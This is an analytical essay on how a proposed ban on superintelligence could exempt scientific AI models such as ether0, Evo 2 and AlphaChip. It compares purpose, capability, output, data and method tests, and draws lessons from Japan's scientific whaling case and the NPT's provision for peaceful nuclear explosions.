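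Narayanan and colleagues report that ether0's intensive chemistry training removed Mistral-Small's general ability to follow instructions and to chat, including over several turns. They didn't train ether0 to use software tools, which the original model could do. They don't expect it to do well even in inorganic chemistry, for instance at generating crystal structures, because it learned mostly from organic molecules. ether0 would therefore have been a failure if someone had planned to improve a general-purpose model under cover of chemistry.

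The training method, however, is not specific to chemistry. Problems on which all the answers got the same reward could make up 90% of a batch, which wastes most of the compute. The team reduced this waste by keeping a store of problems that had recently produced a mixture of right and wrong answers and drawing part of each batch from it. The same technique would work for any subject in which a program can check the answers, including programming.

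### How far skills carry over

The best reply to the relabelling argument is that specialised data and specialised tests produce specialised skill. Ether0 supports this, and so do the poor results of general models on scientific tasks. DeepSeek-R1, a general model known for its mathematics and programming, solved fewer than 1% of the problems in many of ether0's task categories. *Intern-S1-Pro* reports that GPT-5.2, OpenAI's general-purpose model, scored 100 on AIME 2025 but only 13.6 on SciReasoner, a set of 149 scientific tasks. The Intern-S1-Pro model scored 55.5 on SciReasoner but 74.3 on programming problems, where GPT-5.2 scored 87.7. These scores would be very hard to explain if reasoning were a single skill that improved everywhere at once.

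Practice explains some of the gap. Shanghai's model had trained on the dataset behind at least one of the scientific tests on which it had a large lead, and the other companies' models may never have seen questions in that format, just as an able chemist does badly on an exam written in unfamiliar notation. But this explanation counts against the relabelling argument, because skill gained by practising a particular format doesn't carry over to other tasks.

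The Shanghai team even warns that simply mixing scientific data with ordinary text can cause "negative transfer", in which learning one thing makes the model worse at another. To avoid this, they rewrote tables of chemical data as sentences, had a strong model write out the reasoning behind bare numerical answers, and put different standing instructions in front of scientific and general examples so that the model would keep the two apart. They give no figures for how bad the conflict was, but they evidently thought it was bad enough to justify the extra work.

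The third premise therefore looks weak, but the relabelling argument does not need it. Intern-S1-Pro is good at general tasks mostly because its developers trained it on them as well as on scientific tasks. They wanted an agent that could plan and carry out scientific work, and they tested it on tasks such as handling customer requests for a telephone company (where it scored 80.9, against 76.6 for GPT-5.2) and finding the right button on a screen (93.6). These are reasonable tests of whether an agent can follow a plan and operate software, but those abilities are also useful for work outside science.

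So the exemption is more likely to protect general training done as part of a scientific project than general ability that emerges from training on chemistry. The company with the "materials discovery" model told the regulator that its model needed code and web text to read papers. Shanghai AI Laboratory could correctly say the same. A regulator could ask for evidence that this training helps the science, but developers could often provide it. FutureHouse, for example, could provide its comparison of answers with and without reasoning.

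The argument's conclusion is also too strong for the projects that exist. A ban on superintelligence is meant to stop models from becoming more capable than today's. Intern-S1 scored 77.3 on GPQA when xAI's Grok-4 scored 87.5, so Intern-S1's general abilities added little to what people could already use. But seven months later, Intern-S1-Pro, with four times as many parameters and another six trillion tokens of training, scored 93.1 on AIME 2025, up from Intern-S1's 86.0. A scientific programme that kept making such improvements during a halt would eventually have the best general-purpose model anywhere, without having set out to build one.

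### When general models do the science

In 2025 the usual complaint was that general models were poor at science. Bai and colleagues plotted the leading open models' scores and found that they had risen quickly on popular tests but stayed flat on chemistry and materials. Google's Gemini line then went from 40.4 to 58.3 on SmolInstruct within about a year. The later score is higher than the original Intern-S1's, although the test may have been run differently in the two Shanghai papers.

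By the autumn of 2026, the companies that build general AI were publishing science themselves. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many with proofs in Lean. OpenAI warned that the results without Lean proofs could contain errors, The Next Web reported. In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its general-purpose model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The credit is disputed because a group in Copenhagen told the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude.

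The developer of a general model doesn't need to relabel it as a scientific one, because the science is real. A regulator looking for general AI disguised as a chemistry model will instead be shown a general model with a list of theorems. If results like these counted towards an exemption, the regulator would also have to settle disputes over credit, and the developer would have an incentive to claim as much as possible.

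The MIRI draft distinguishes between using a model and making the next one. A mathematician could keep proving theorems with an existing model, but OpenAI would need a carveout to train a larger one, even if the larger model would prove more theorems. The problem is that every good result strengthens the case for a carveout.

The political version of this case appeared in November 2026, when Townhall, a conservative American website, published an opinion piece by Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Thayer wants AI companies to stop racing towards recursive self-improvement and "start curing disease". He proposes that each leading developer commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, and that the president direct the Genesis Mission towards curing cancer before his term ends. Thayer says developers have already promised the mission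 $2.4 billion in computing, and cites an estimate that they now use less than 40% of their computing power to run models for users.

Thayer opposes self-improvement, wants evaluators inside the companies to check the pledge, and isn't trying to evade a ban. But the pledge limits only the share of computing used for development, not the amount. If a company now uses 60% of its computing for development and cuts that to 25%, development will use as much computing as before once the company's total has grown 2.4-fold. The pledge also doesn't limit what a cancer programme may train. Thayer suggests that computing power may now be the bottleneck in biomedical discovery, and anyone who believes this will want bigger models for cancer as well as more use of existing ones.

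His timetable is not credible. The term ends in January 2029, and clinical trials of a new drug usually take longer than the time left. More computing does little to shorten them. But the appeal would last even if the deadline were missed, because cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. An official who refused a training run that might help would have to defend the refusal in public, and most of the pressure on that official would come from honest people.

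### Pretext, mixed motives and accidents

Three quite different kinds of people could end up doing general AI work under a science exemption, and a rule that works for one kind would fail with the others.

Someone acting on a pretext doesn't care about the science. The materials company would be an example if its managers had chosen crystals only to get the exemption. Such people deceive the regulator, so the natural remedy is to punish the deception. The MIRI draft would have each country set penalties in proportion to the violation and severe enough to deter it. Penalties work on such people because they know they are deceiving the regulator. Proving the deception would be difficult, since an honest company's application would look much the same.

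People with mixed motives want both the science and the general ability. Shanghai AI Laboratory says so in print, and Lila's slogan amounts to the same thing. A rule against deception wouldn't apply to them, because they aren't deceiving anyone, and a rule based on their main purpose would only start an argument about how much of the work serves each purpose. The rule should set out what they may build before they start, whatever their reasons. The draft's compute limits already work like this. For smaller projects, Article IX suggests placing auditors from the United States and China inside organisations whose work is hard to distinguish from restricted research. That could be a heavy burden for a laboratory like FutureHouse, which would have to host foreign officials because its chemistry work resembles restricted research.

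The last case is accidental discovery. The hydrologists with the flood model might find that their shortcut also works on text, or a chemist might find a way of choosing training problems that makes every kind of reinforcement learning more efficient. They have done nothing wrong, and the regulator mainly needs them to report what they found. Article IX would require each country to set up a secure way to report and contain such discoveries. However, it doesn't promise that people who report will escape the penalties, and Article VIII would forbid publishing or teaching the finding if the technical body classed it as prohibited. A doctoral student who reported a discovery could lose a thesis. Many people would keep quiet instead.

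A promise of immunity would help if it covered only what happened before the report. If a chemist discovers the shortcut by accident and then spends a year testing it on larger and larger language models, that testing is deliberate.

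## Which tests could mark out the exempt work?

Before an official can excuse a chemist for accidentally discovering a restricted method, someone has to decide whether her research was exempt when she began it. Drafters of treaties and laws have used at least five tests that could settle this. The tests depend on the purpose of the work, what the model can do, what it outputs, what data it was trained on, or whether the work produces a new method. Most of these drafters weren't trying to protect science from a ban, so some of their wording is poorly suited to that purpose.

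### A list of permitted subjects

A purpose test looks simple. Article VIII of the MIRI draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, permits and encourages research on specific applications. It lists medical diagnostics, drug discovery, materials science, climate modelling and robotics for specific tasks, and ends with "other specialized applications".

This list has almost no effect on which projects are exempt. A project's subject doesn't need to be named, because the last item covers any specialised application. Archaeologists who train a small network to date pottery would qualify. Working on a named subject isn't enough either, because the paragraph applies only to research that "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A climate institute that trains a better large language model to read papers and write simulation code is working on a listed subject but fails this condition.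 Both groups would get the same answer if the list were removed, but removing the condition would let the climate institute go ahead under Article VIII.

The article doesn't tell officials to presume anything in favour of a listed field, though the list may reassure scientists, and a sympathetic official might rely on it in a doubtful case.

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts some models based on purpose alone. It does not apply to models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A scientist can apply this test before training anything. Nobody has to measure the model, so the test would exempt a genome model of any size if it were built only for research.

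The clause would fail badly if it were copied into a ban, because research on making language models more capable is also scientific research and development. A company could claim the exemption without hiding anything. European lawmakers could accept this because most of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a product on the market or into use, but a ban on superintelligence has to stop the development itself.

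The word "sole" creates the opposite error. AlphaFold 3 came from Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs for profit, so a strict official could say that research was not the model's sole purpose. A programme's real purpose can also be hard to establish, as the International Court of Justice found when it examined Japan's scientific whaling.

### What the model can do

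Article VIII's condition is a capability test, and it addresses what Scher and colleagues fear. A company can't pass it by hiring chemists or renaming a project. But the article doesn't define "general cognitive capabilities" or name a way to measure them.

The article's reach is less certain because Scher and colleagues write in the accompanying notes that the ban has to cover any work that could make AI systems more capable or cheaper to train. Taken literally, that includes a better flood model. The article itself is narrower, because its ban on better training methods concerns general-purpose systems, and it ought to prevail over the notes. A scientist who was unsure could ask the technical body's Research Controls division, where each member country would have a representative. But the division could propose changes to the definition, so an answer it gave at the start of a five-year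 project might no longer apply by the end.

The Sanders-Casar bill tests for particular abilities. It defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and then lists six, according to Reason. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows any of them. A university could therefore break the law by keeping a copy of an open general-purpose model, and a medical charity could break it by paying for one. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that the prison sentences would also apply to some people who break the law recklessly, even if they didn't intend to.

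Neither the one-page summary by Sanders and Casar nor their press release on the bill's introduction mentions an exemption for scientific or specialised systems. Whether the bill covered a scientific model would therefore depend heavily on how a court read the six traits.

The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. AlphaChip, a Google DeepMind model that lays out computer chips, is a good test of that wording. It places a chip's large blocks one at a time and is trained to produce layouts with short wires and little crowding. Google has used it on several generations of its own AI chips, though some chip researchers dispute that it beats older software.

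AlphaChip probably doesn't "greatly accelerate" AI research. If a step takes up a fraction p of a project's time, and a tool makes that step k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

Suppose layout takes a twentieth of the time needed to design a chip, and AlphaChip does it 100 times as fast. Chip design as a whole then speeds up by a factor of 1/(0.95 + 0.0005), or about 1.05. Chip design is only one part of AI development, so AI development as a whole speeds up by even less.

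The word "automate" poses a greater legal risk to AlphaChip because, as Reason observes, it "needs no adverb", and AlphaChip does automate one step of the process. But if one step were enough, the law would also cover the ordinary software that translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and Congress can hardly mean to outlaw that. The sensible reading is that a system must automate most of the process, which would make AlphaChip legal.

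AlphaEvolve, the search system that shortened Gemini's training, is more likely to have the trait, because its users can apply it to any problem they can write an evaluator for, including many in AI research. The bill concerns what a system can do, so if Google's copy has the trait, Schrödinger's copy has it too, even though Schrödinger uses it for chemistry. The same wording probably wouldn't cover AlphaTensor, an older and more specialised search model that could look only for ways to multiply matrices, even though faster matrix multiplication would make almost every neural network cheaper to train.

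The bill's treatment of weapons shows how much it matters whether a law forbids a capacity or a use. In the press release that Orlando Advocate reprinted, Casar spoke of AI's capacity to develop biochemical weapons. On a press call the same day, Common Dreams reported, he described a prohibition on using AI to design nuclear and biological weapons. A ban on the capacity might outlaw a protein-design tool that nobody had misused, which a ban on the use would allow.

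Genome models are the most exposed. In their release, the sponsors also warn that AI models "can create never-before-seen viruses". That may refer to work from 2025 in which researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford used the Evo models to design complete virus genomes. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, and doctors hope to use others like them against infections that resist antibiotics. A court might find that a model able to do this could also help with a weapon, which would make Evo 2 illegal under a law against superintelligence.

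A narrower capability test is already before the U.S. Congress in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 to make developers submit advanced systems for government testing. Under its definition, an artificial superintelligence must have three characteristics, or be easy to modify to have all three. It must work autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed humans across most domains or tasks, and potentially be able to change itself in ways that could escape human control. No weather or protein model comes close to any of these. Sanders and Casar require only one of the six traits on their list, so one loosely worded trait can catch a whole field.

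Requiring all three creates a loophole, because a developer can stop just short of the last one. A very capable general model that waits for instructions might count as legal until someone wrote the short program that lets it run by itself. The words "can easily be modified" mostly close this loophole.

The testing duty in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill applies to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, whatever its capabilities, with no exception for narrow models. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress approved it by joint resolution. Scientists would find it much easier to plan under that rule than under thresholds that an international body can change in an emergency. The rule would also be slow to change if methods improved.

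### What comes out of the model

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". This is another capability test, and it is hard to apply. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give a simpler working rule, which treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video.

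The half of this rule about outputs has several advantages as an exemption for science. An inspector can see in minutes whether a model produces sentences or wind speeds, a developer can't easily disguise this, and nobody has to agree on what intelligence is. Evo 2 and ESM3, which the MIRI draft's compute ceiling would ban, produce biological sequences and structures, so they would be exempt. A weather model would stay exempt even if its developers used a hundred times as much compute as any weather model has needed so far.

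The working rule can be too broad when a scientific model uses language. ether0 answers with molecules but reasons in English, so it generates language. Its training compute also includes that of Mistral-Small, the 24-billion-parameter model it was built on. By the 6ND estimate, a model of that size reaches 10^23 operations after about 700 billion tokens, and developers usually train such models on several trillion. ether0 therefore looks general-purpose under the rule, even though its chemistry training destroyed its ability to chat. The Commission calls its rule indicative, so a developer can argue that a model meets it but handles only a narrow range of tasks, though officials would then have to measure capability again to judge that argument.

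A dishonest developer could disguise a general-purpose model as a scientific tool by filtering its output. For example, a company could sell customers a chemistry product that is really a general-purpose model with a filter that deletes everything except chemical formulas, while its own engineers use the unfiltered model to write software. An output test therefore has to cover what the model produces before any filtering, and it has to cover every copy of the model.

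Even a model's unfiltered output may not show what the model can do. Some AI agents operate a computer by moving the mouse and pressing keys. Such an agent could, in principle, produce only clicks and keystrokes, which are neither language nor pictures, and still write a novel or train another model. Similarly, Lean is used to check mathematical proofs, but it's also a full programming language, so a model that writes only Lean could in principle write ordinary software. A usable rule would have to list the allowed outputs, such as atomic positions or rainfall maps, because a list of forbidden outputs would miss things like keystrokes.

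### What the model learned from

The United States has singled out models trained on one kind of scientific data for closer oversight rather than exemption. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained on "primarily biological sequence data" the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower, because the government worried that such models might help someone make a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

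A Treasury rule on investment in China, which took effect that same month, makes a similar distinction. It bars Americans from certain investments in companies that develop AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury of such investments if the system was trained with more than 10^23 operations, whatever the data. In December 2025 Congress put the programme into statute and told the Treasury to write new regulations, so these thresholds could change.

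These rules do the opposite of exempting such work. A government worried about superintelligence would be less concerned about a model trained on DNA than about one trained on text, while a government worried about biological weapons would be more concerned. A ban with both aims could exempt Evo 2 from one restriction and subject it to another, which is reasonable as long as the law keeps the two separate.

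A big advantage of using data as the test is that inspectors can look at the files before training starts, rather than having to predict what the model will be able to do. A model trained only on temperature, wind and humidity will not learn to write computer programs, however large it is.

If a ban exempted models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, a company could get a language model exempted by adding DNA to its training data. Suppose the company wanted to train on nine trillion tokens of text. It could add the 9.3 trillion letters of DNA used to train Evo 2, which are public, and DNA would then make up 51% of the tokens. The company would pay for about twice as much computing, but its language model would be exempt.

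The 51% also depends on counting in tokens. A token of English text averages about four characters, while each letter of DNA is a separate token. The same mixture is about 21% DNA when measured in characters. A law would have to specify the unit, or developers would choose the one that suited them.

Padding becomes expensive when the law also caps compute. If the cap is C and the law requires a share s of the training to use scientific data, at most

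(1 − s) × C

is left for everything else. With a cap of 10^24 operations and a required share of nine-tenths, a company could spend 10^23 on general text. That is a tenth of what the cap would otherwise allow. A high share and a low cap therefore work much better together than either does alone.

Raising the share to 100% would stop the padding but would hurt honest projects. A hospital that trained a model on microscope slides and the pathologists' written reports explaining them would lose the exemption because of the reports. Scientific papers are a harder case because they are scientific data by any ordinary definition but also several million examples of people reasoning in prose.

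A data test also needs a rule for whose training counts. FutureHouse trained ether0 on only chemistry problems and their answers, but it started from a model that Mistral had trained on general text. If only the last developer's data counts, anyone can take the best open general-purpose model, train it on some chemistry and call the result scientific, but if all the data counts, every scientific language model built on a general one fails.

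### Exempting the model but restricting the method

None of these tests would stop Evo 2's architecture from reaching developers of language models. A method test would let biologists keep the genome model but restrict what they could publish about building it. Article VIII takes this approach to improvements that carry over enough to general AI. Scher and colleagues would ban publishing, teaching, funding or hosting prohibited research, or supplying tools for it. They would class less dangerous work as "controlled", and national authorities would monitor it and share it with the Research Controls division for review.

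This is the only one of the five tests that deals with transfer, and some methods would pass it easily. The MACE models, which predict the forces between atoms, have a symmetry from physics built in, so if a user rotates a molecule, the predicted forces rotate with it. Text has no such symmetry, so a regulator could let chemists publish freely on rotational symmetry without weakening the ban.

AlphaFold 2 combines specialised and general methods. Part of its network handles rotations in space and is of little use for language. But DeepMind also trained the model on its own confident predictions, a technique that works on almost any kind of data. The same paper describes both methods, and both contributed to the model's accuracy. If a censor removed the general one, other biologists would be left with a method that didn't reproduce the published accuracy.

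Withholding the code alone would achieve little, judging by what happened with AlphaFold 3. Google DeepMind described the model in *Nature* in May 2024 but offered it only through a website with limits on use. Many scientists complained that they couldn't check the work. By the time the company released the code for academic use that November, other groups had built similar models from the published description. To keep a method secret for more than a few months, a regulator would have to suppress the description as well, and then reviewers couldn't judge the paper.

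Releasing a model also reveals much of its design, because other people need the architecture to run it. A laboratory could instead keep the model on its own servers and let outsiders send in inputs. That might suit a weather centre, but it would be a serious loss for biologists who need to adapt the model to their own organism or who can't send patients' data to somebody else's computer.

To find out whether a new architecture for modelling DNA would help language models, someone has to train language models with it, and the ban forbids that experiment. The Research Controls division could run such tests itself, in secret, but it would then become a laboratory for improving general AI. It could instead guess from the mathematics, though the gains may appear only at large scale, and researchers are often wrong about which ideas will work.

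A method test can also reach scientists who don't use machine learning. Scher and colleagues want the option of restricting other approaches if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. Their examples include fast genetic algorithms, which improve candidate solutions by mutation and selection, and "GOFAI", or good old-fashioned AI, in which programs reason by explicit rules. They also include connectomics, the mapping of connections between nerve cells, which is mostly done by neuroscientists studying flies and mice. A map of a mouse's brain would be exempt under the other tests because it isn't an AI model, but a future research ban might still cover it.

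### Six cases

Each test in the table works as an exemption. "Purpose" exempts work on a specialised application, without the condition in Article VIII. "Capability" exempts a system that neither advances general abilities nor automates most of AI research, and it ignores the weapons trait. "Output" exempts a model that can't generate language, images or video. "Data" exempts a model trained primarily on one field's data. "Method" exempts work whose new methods are useful only in its own field.

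| Case | Purpose | Capability | Output | Data | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-structure model (AlphaFold 3) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Partly exempt |
| Weather model (GraphCast) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Genome language model (Evo 2) | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Not exempt |
| Chemistry reasoning model (ether0) | Exempt | Probably exempt | Not exempt | Only if the base model's data doesn't count | Not exempt |
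| Chip-layout model (AlphaChip) | Exempt | Probably exempt | Exempt | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Theorem prover (AlphaProof) | Exempt | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not exempt |

The purpose test exempts everything, so it is a poor one to rely on. The method test is the strictest and would be the hardest for an official to apply. Four of the six models are exempt under both the output test and the data test. Those two tests could work well for a drafter who mainly wanted to protect domain models, though neither would stop Evo 2's methods from spreading.

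How a law combines the tests matters as much as which ones it uses. If passing any one test is enough, all six models are exempt, and so is the company with the "materials discovery" model, because it would claim a specialised purpose. If a model has to pass all five, only GraphCast and AlphaChip have a good chance. Even FGN, another weather model, could fail, because its loss function is so close to the one Tencent used for language.

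AlphaChip's row is the most surprising, because it is the only model of the six whose ordinary use directly helps AI companies. The tests apply to the model, which is narrow, but what matters is which chips a company designs with it. A separate rule in Article VIII restricts the design of more efficient AI chips, whatever tools the designers use, so an engineer could use AlphaChip for a washing machine's controller but not for a new AI accelerator. A rule about use works well here because a finished chip is a physical object whose purpose inspectors can usually recognise.

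The theorem prover is the hardest case. AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, writes proofs in Lean. DeepMind started from a network trained on code and mathematical text, then had it attempt millions of problems, rewarding it when Lean accepted a proof. AlphaProof can't hold a conversation or plan a holiday, but people can state many problems as mathematics, including whether a program has a security flaw, and the training procedure would suit any task that a computer can check.

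AlphaProof's training data is hard to classify for the same reason. The network learned from mathematics, which is a field, but also from code, which is used throughout the software industry. A regulator might accept AlphaProof as a specialised tool and still refuse the next version if its developers added more ordinary code to make it better at proofs. The label "theorem prover" also covers very different systems. OpenAI's 2026 proofs in Lean came from a model that also wrote up its results in English, so it would fail the output test.

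### Keeping the tools and banning the rest

Some of the strongest supporters of a ban are confident that society can keep specialised AI. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, argues for this in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He wants to prevent AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. The strictest controls would apply to systems with all three, and developers could go on building powerful tools that lacked at least one.

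On Aguirre's account, AlphaFold is acceptable because it is very capable at one task but neither general nor autonomous. A chatbot that answers questions is general and fairly capable, but it isn't autonomous because it responds only when prompted. Aguirre objects only to systems that combine high capability, generality and autonomy, so his approach would still allow a good deal of useful AI. This also explains why people can favour a ban while praising AI for medicine.

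A narrow range of abilities is much better protection than a lack of autonomy. A programmer can make a general-purpose model more autonomous by writing a loop that feeds its answers back to it, as the builders of research agents do. The same loop around GraphCast produces a longer weather forecast, and nobody can make GraphCast general without training effectively a new model. An exemption for specialised tools should therefore probably depend on how narrow their abilities are.

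ControlAI also wants to keep specialised AI, but its British bill defines superintelligence by its power to overcome the state's defences. All six models in the table are far outside that definition. The definition therefore leaves room for scientific work, but it does little to cover systems on the way to superintelligence. ControlAI covers those with a list of lesser capabilities and an offence of automating AI research, which could again cover tools such as AlphaEvolve.

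One objection is that people can assemble general ability from narrow parts. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) described many specialised AI services that together do whatever a single general system could do, including developing new services. Drexler thought this might be safer than building one general agent, but it could be worse for a regulator, because each service might pass the tests by itself. The danger is limited at present because a large language model usually chooses the tools and passes work among them, and a ban would already cover improvements to that model. The danger would become serious if developers learned to coordinate specialised tools without one.

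In Reason, Del Schlangen complains that Sanders and Casar's bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done, and that it mentions recursive self-improvement without defining it. The first complaint won't persuade anyone who thinks the harm would be irreversible. The second is fair, and "could lead to" is a very loose phrase for a criminal law, because almost any advance in computing could lead to superintelligence by some route.

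A deeper dispute is whether "general" means anything precise. In December 2025 Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued that there is no such thing as general intelligence, since humans are highly specialised. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, the ability to do everything. Hassabis seems right that people can learn an enormous variety of tasks, which separates them from GraphCast, and a law can make that distinction without a perfect definition of "general".

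A court would need a test to decide a close case. Both American bills refer to human performance across "most domains", and whether a system meets that standard depends on how human activity is divided up. Mathematics could count as one domain or as twenty, from number theory to the verification of aircraft software. A legislature that wanted predictable results would have to attach a list of domains with a test for each, and settle how many of them a theorem prover covers before anyone built a better prover.

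## What happened when other prohibitions exempted science?

The 1946 International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets governments exempt research from its limits. Japan killed about ten thousand whales in the Antarctic under that exemption before a court ruled against Japan in 2014. Governments have also tried to leave room for science when controlling nuclear explosions and experiments that make viruses more dangerous. In each case, people had strong reasons to argue over what counted as research.

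### Whaling for research

The convention's drafters wanted to conserve whales so that the industry could go on hunting them. Member governments set the detailed rules through the International Whaling Commission, which in 1982 adopted a moratorium setting every commercial catch limit at zero. Article VIII overrides those rules by letting any member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and decide how many may be killed. A committee of scientists comments on each permit beforehand but can't block it. The permit holder may sell the meat.

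Japan objected to the moratorium, then withdrew its objection in 1986. The moratorium applied to Japan after the 1986–87 season, and Japan began a research programme called JARPA in the Antarctic the next season. It killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in 2005 with a yearly target of 850 minke whales, about double JARPA's target, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The stated aims included monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem and modelling how whale species compete for food. Australia sued in 2010, calling the research a guise for commercial whaling.

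In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice treated Article VIII as two requirements. A programme must involve scientific research, and the killing must be "for purposes of" that research. The judges declined to define science. Australia had proposed four criteria (a defined question, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks), but the judges thought these mostly described good research rather than what the treaty required. JARPA II easily met the first requirement because its staff collected and analysed data systematically.

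Japan lost on the second requirement. The court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". Neither a government's own opinion nor its officials' private motives settle this. Japan could want meat and jobs as well as knowledge, as long as the research aims alone justified the killing. But it couldn't kill more whales than the research needed to fund the work. Japan had to explain its choices, but it didn't have to show they were the best available.

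The court weighed seven factors.

| Factor | What the court found |
|---|---|
| Use of lethal methods | Reasonable for some data, such as stomach contents, but Japan showed no study of whether other methods could replace some of the killing |
| Scale of killing | About twice the earlier programme's target for minke whales, for largely similar aims |
| Choice of sample sizes | Poorly explained, and too small for fin and humpback whales by Japan's own calculations |
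| Target compared with actual catch | About 450 minke whales in an average year instead of 850, 18 fin whales in seven seasons, and no humpbacks |
| Time frame | No end date |
| Scientific output | Two peer-reviewed papers, after Japan had killed about 3,600 minke whales |
| Cooperation with other researchers | Little evidence of any |

The two papers used data from seven whales and two whales, and neither addressed the programme's stated aims.

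### How a sample size can hide a motive

The sample sizes probably did Japan the most damage, and the court's treatment of them is the most useful part of the judgment for anyone drafting an exemption for AI. To detect a steady trend in a population, researchers need roughly

n = k / (b² T³)

animals a year, where b is the yearly change they want to be able to detect, T is the number of years, and k depends on how certain they want to be. Doubling the length of the study therefore cuts the yearly catch to about an eighth.

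Japan's research plan contained a table of such calculations. To detect a fall of 1.5% a year in the share of mature female minke whales that were pregnant, starting from 90%, the programme needed to catch 663 whales a year for six years or 87 a year for twelve. In a six-year study, detecting a fall of 1% a year required 1,617 whales annually, and detecting a fall of 2% required 348. A scientist could defend any of these choices, but someone who had already decided to catch about 850 whales could also work backwards to a choice that required that many, as Australia accused Japan of doing.

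The court accepted the arithmetic and didn't call a six-year study unreasonable. But it noticed that Japan had used six years for minke whales and twelve for fin and humpback whales, even though the programme was supposed to study how all three species compete. By the plan's own calculation, one measurement required at least 131 fin whales and 131 humpbacks a year, but the target was 50 of each. Japan seldom explained why it chose to detect one rate of change instead of another, yet its choices kept leading to a figure of about 850 minke whales. Japan also weakened its case for the larger target by arguing that its smaller actual catches still produced useful results.

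The court also mentioned some evidence of motive. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was necessary for a stable supply of minke meat, which he said was prized as sashimi. The court's reasoning did not depend on this evidence.

The International Court of Justice found by twelve votes to four that the permits fell outside Article VIII, according to its press release. It ordered Japan to revoke them and to issue no more under JARPA II.

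Japan said it would comply, as the UK Human Rights Blog's *International Court of Justice orders Japan to suspend its Antarctic whaling program* (2014) reported. But the ruling was narrow. Payne (2014), in *Australia v. Japan*, pointed out that it didn't affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out future whaling that met the convention's terms. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the next season. It then changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude disputes about research on marine life, and shortly afterwards, in late 2015, it returned to the Antarctic with a redesigned programme and a target of 333 minke whales a year. In 2019 Japan left the convention and so no longer needed the exemption. It ended its Antarctic hunt and resumed openly commercial whaling in its own waters.

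### The court's test and AI

This test would work quite well for decisions about training compute, because a developer chooses the size of a run much as Japan chooses the size of a catch. Suppose a chemistry model's error falls in proportion to C^−0.1, where C is training compute. That is close to the exponent Gundlach and colleagues measured for small transformers. Cutting the error by 10% takes 2.9 times as much compute, and by 20%, 9.3 times as much. A developer who wanted a very large run could justify it by promising the 20% cut. A regulator using the court's test would ask why chemists need that cut, whether anyone has tried a smaller model, and whether the same application uses a different standard elsewhere. The regulator wouldn't have to prove bad faith.

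The test also deals sensibly with mixed motives. Shanghai AI Laboratory's ambition to build artificial general intelligence wouldn't count against Intern-S1, but the scientific aims alone would have to justify so much training on non-scientific text. A company couldn't defend a bigger general-purpose model by saying that chatbot sales pay for its work on crystals, just as Japan couldn't kill extra whales to fund its research.

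Scientific output would be a much less reliable sign of genuine research in AI than it was in whaling. JARPA II, Japan's whaling programme, published very little, which made its claim to be scientific look weak. But the developers a ban is most meant to restrain, such as OpenAI, could have the strongest scientific output.

The whaling convention also let Japan approve its own permits. The MIRI draft mostly avoids this problem for large training runs, because no government could grant itself a carveout. The draft relies more on national authorities to monitor research, and they might be as lenient with their own country's laboratories as Japan was with its whalers.

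The court's slowness would also matter more for AI. Australia sued five years after JARPA II began, and the judgment took almost four more years. The judgment still protected whales that Japan hadn't yet killed. But if a laboratory published a restricted training method in the first year of a dispute, thousands of people could have copied it by the ninth, and revoking the laboratory's permit wouldn't take the method away from them.

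### Peaceful nuclear explosions

In the 1960s, American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear explosions to dig canals and harbours. In 1962 the United States tested the idea by blasting a crater about 100 metres deep in the Nevada desert. Its programme included 27 nuclear tests, some intended to release natural gas from rock. The Soviet Union set off more than 100 peaceful explosions and used a few of them to put out fires at gas wells. These were genuine engineering projects, though some now look reckless.

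The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* (text published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office) tried to keep these benefits while stopping the spread of bombs. Opened for signature in 1968, it forbids countries without nuclear weapons to acquire any nuclear explosive device, whatever they call it. Under Article V, those countries would instead receive the "potential benefits" of peaceful explosions, under international observation. They would pay as little as possible for the devices and nothing for the research behind them. A country could therefore use a nuclear explosion to dig a harbour without owning the device or learning how to build it.

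That exemption was cleverer than the one for whaling because it didn't depend on the recipient's honesty, but nobody ever used it. The explosions left radioactivity behind, gas companies didn't want radioactive gas, and conventional explosives could do most of the digging.

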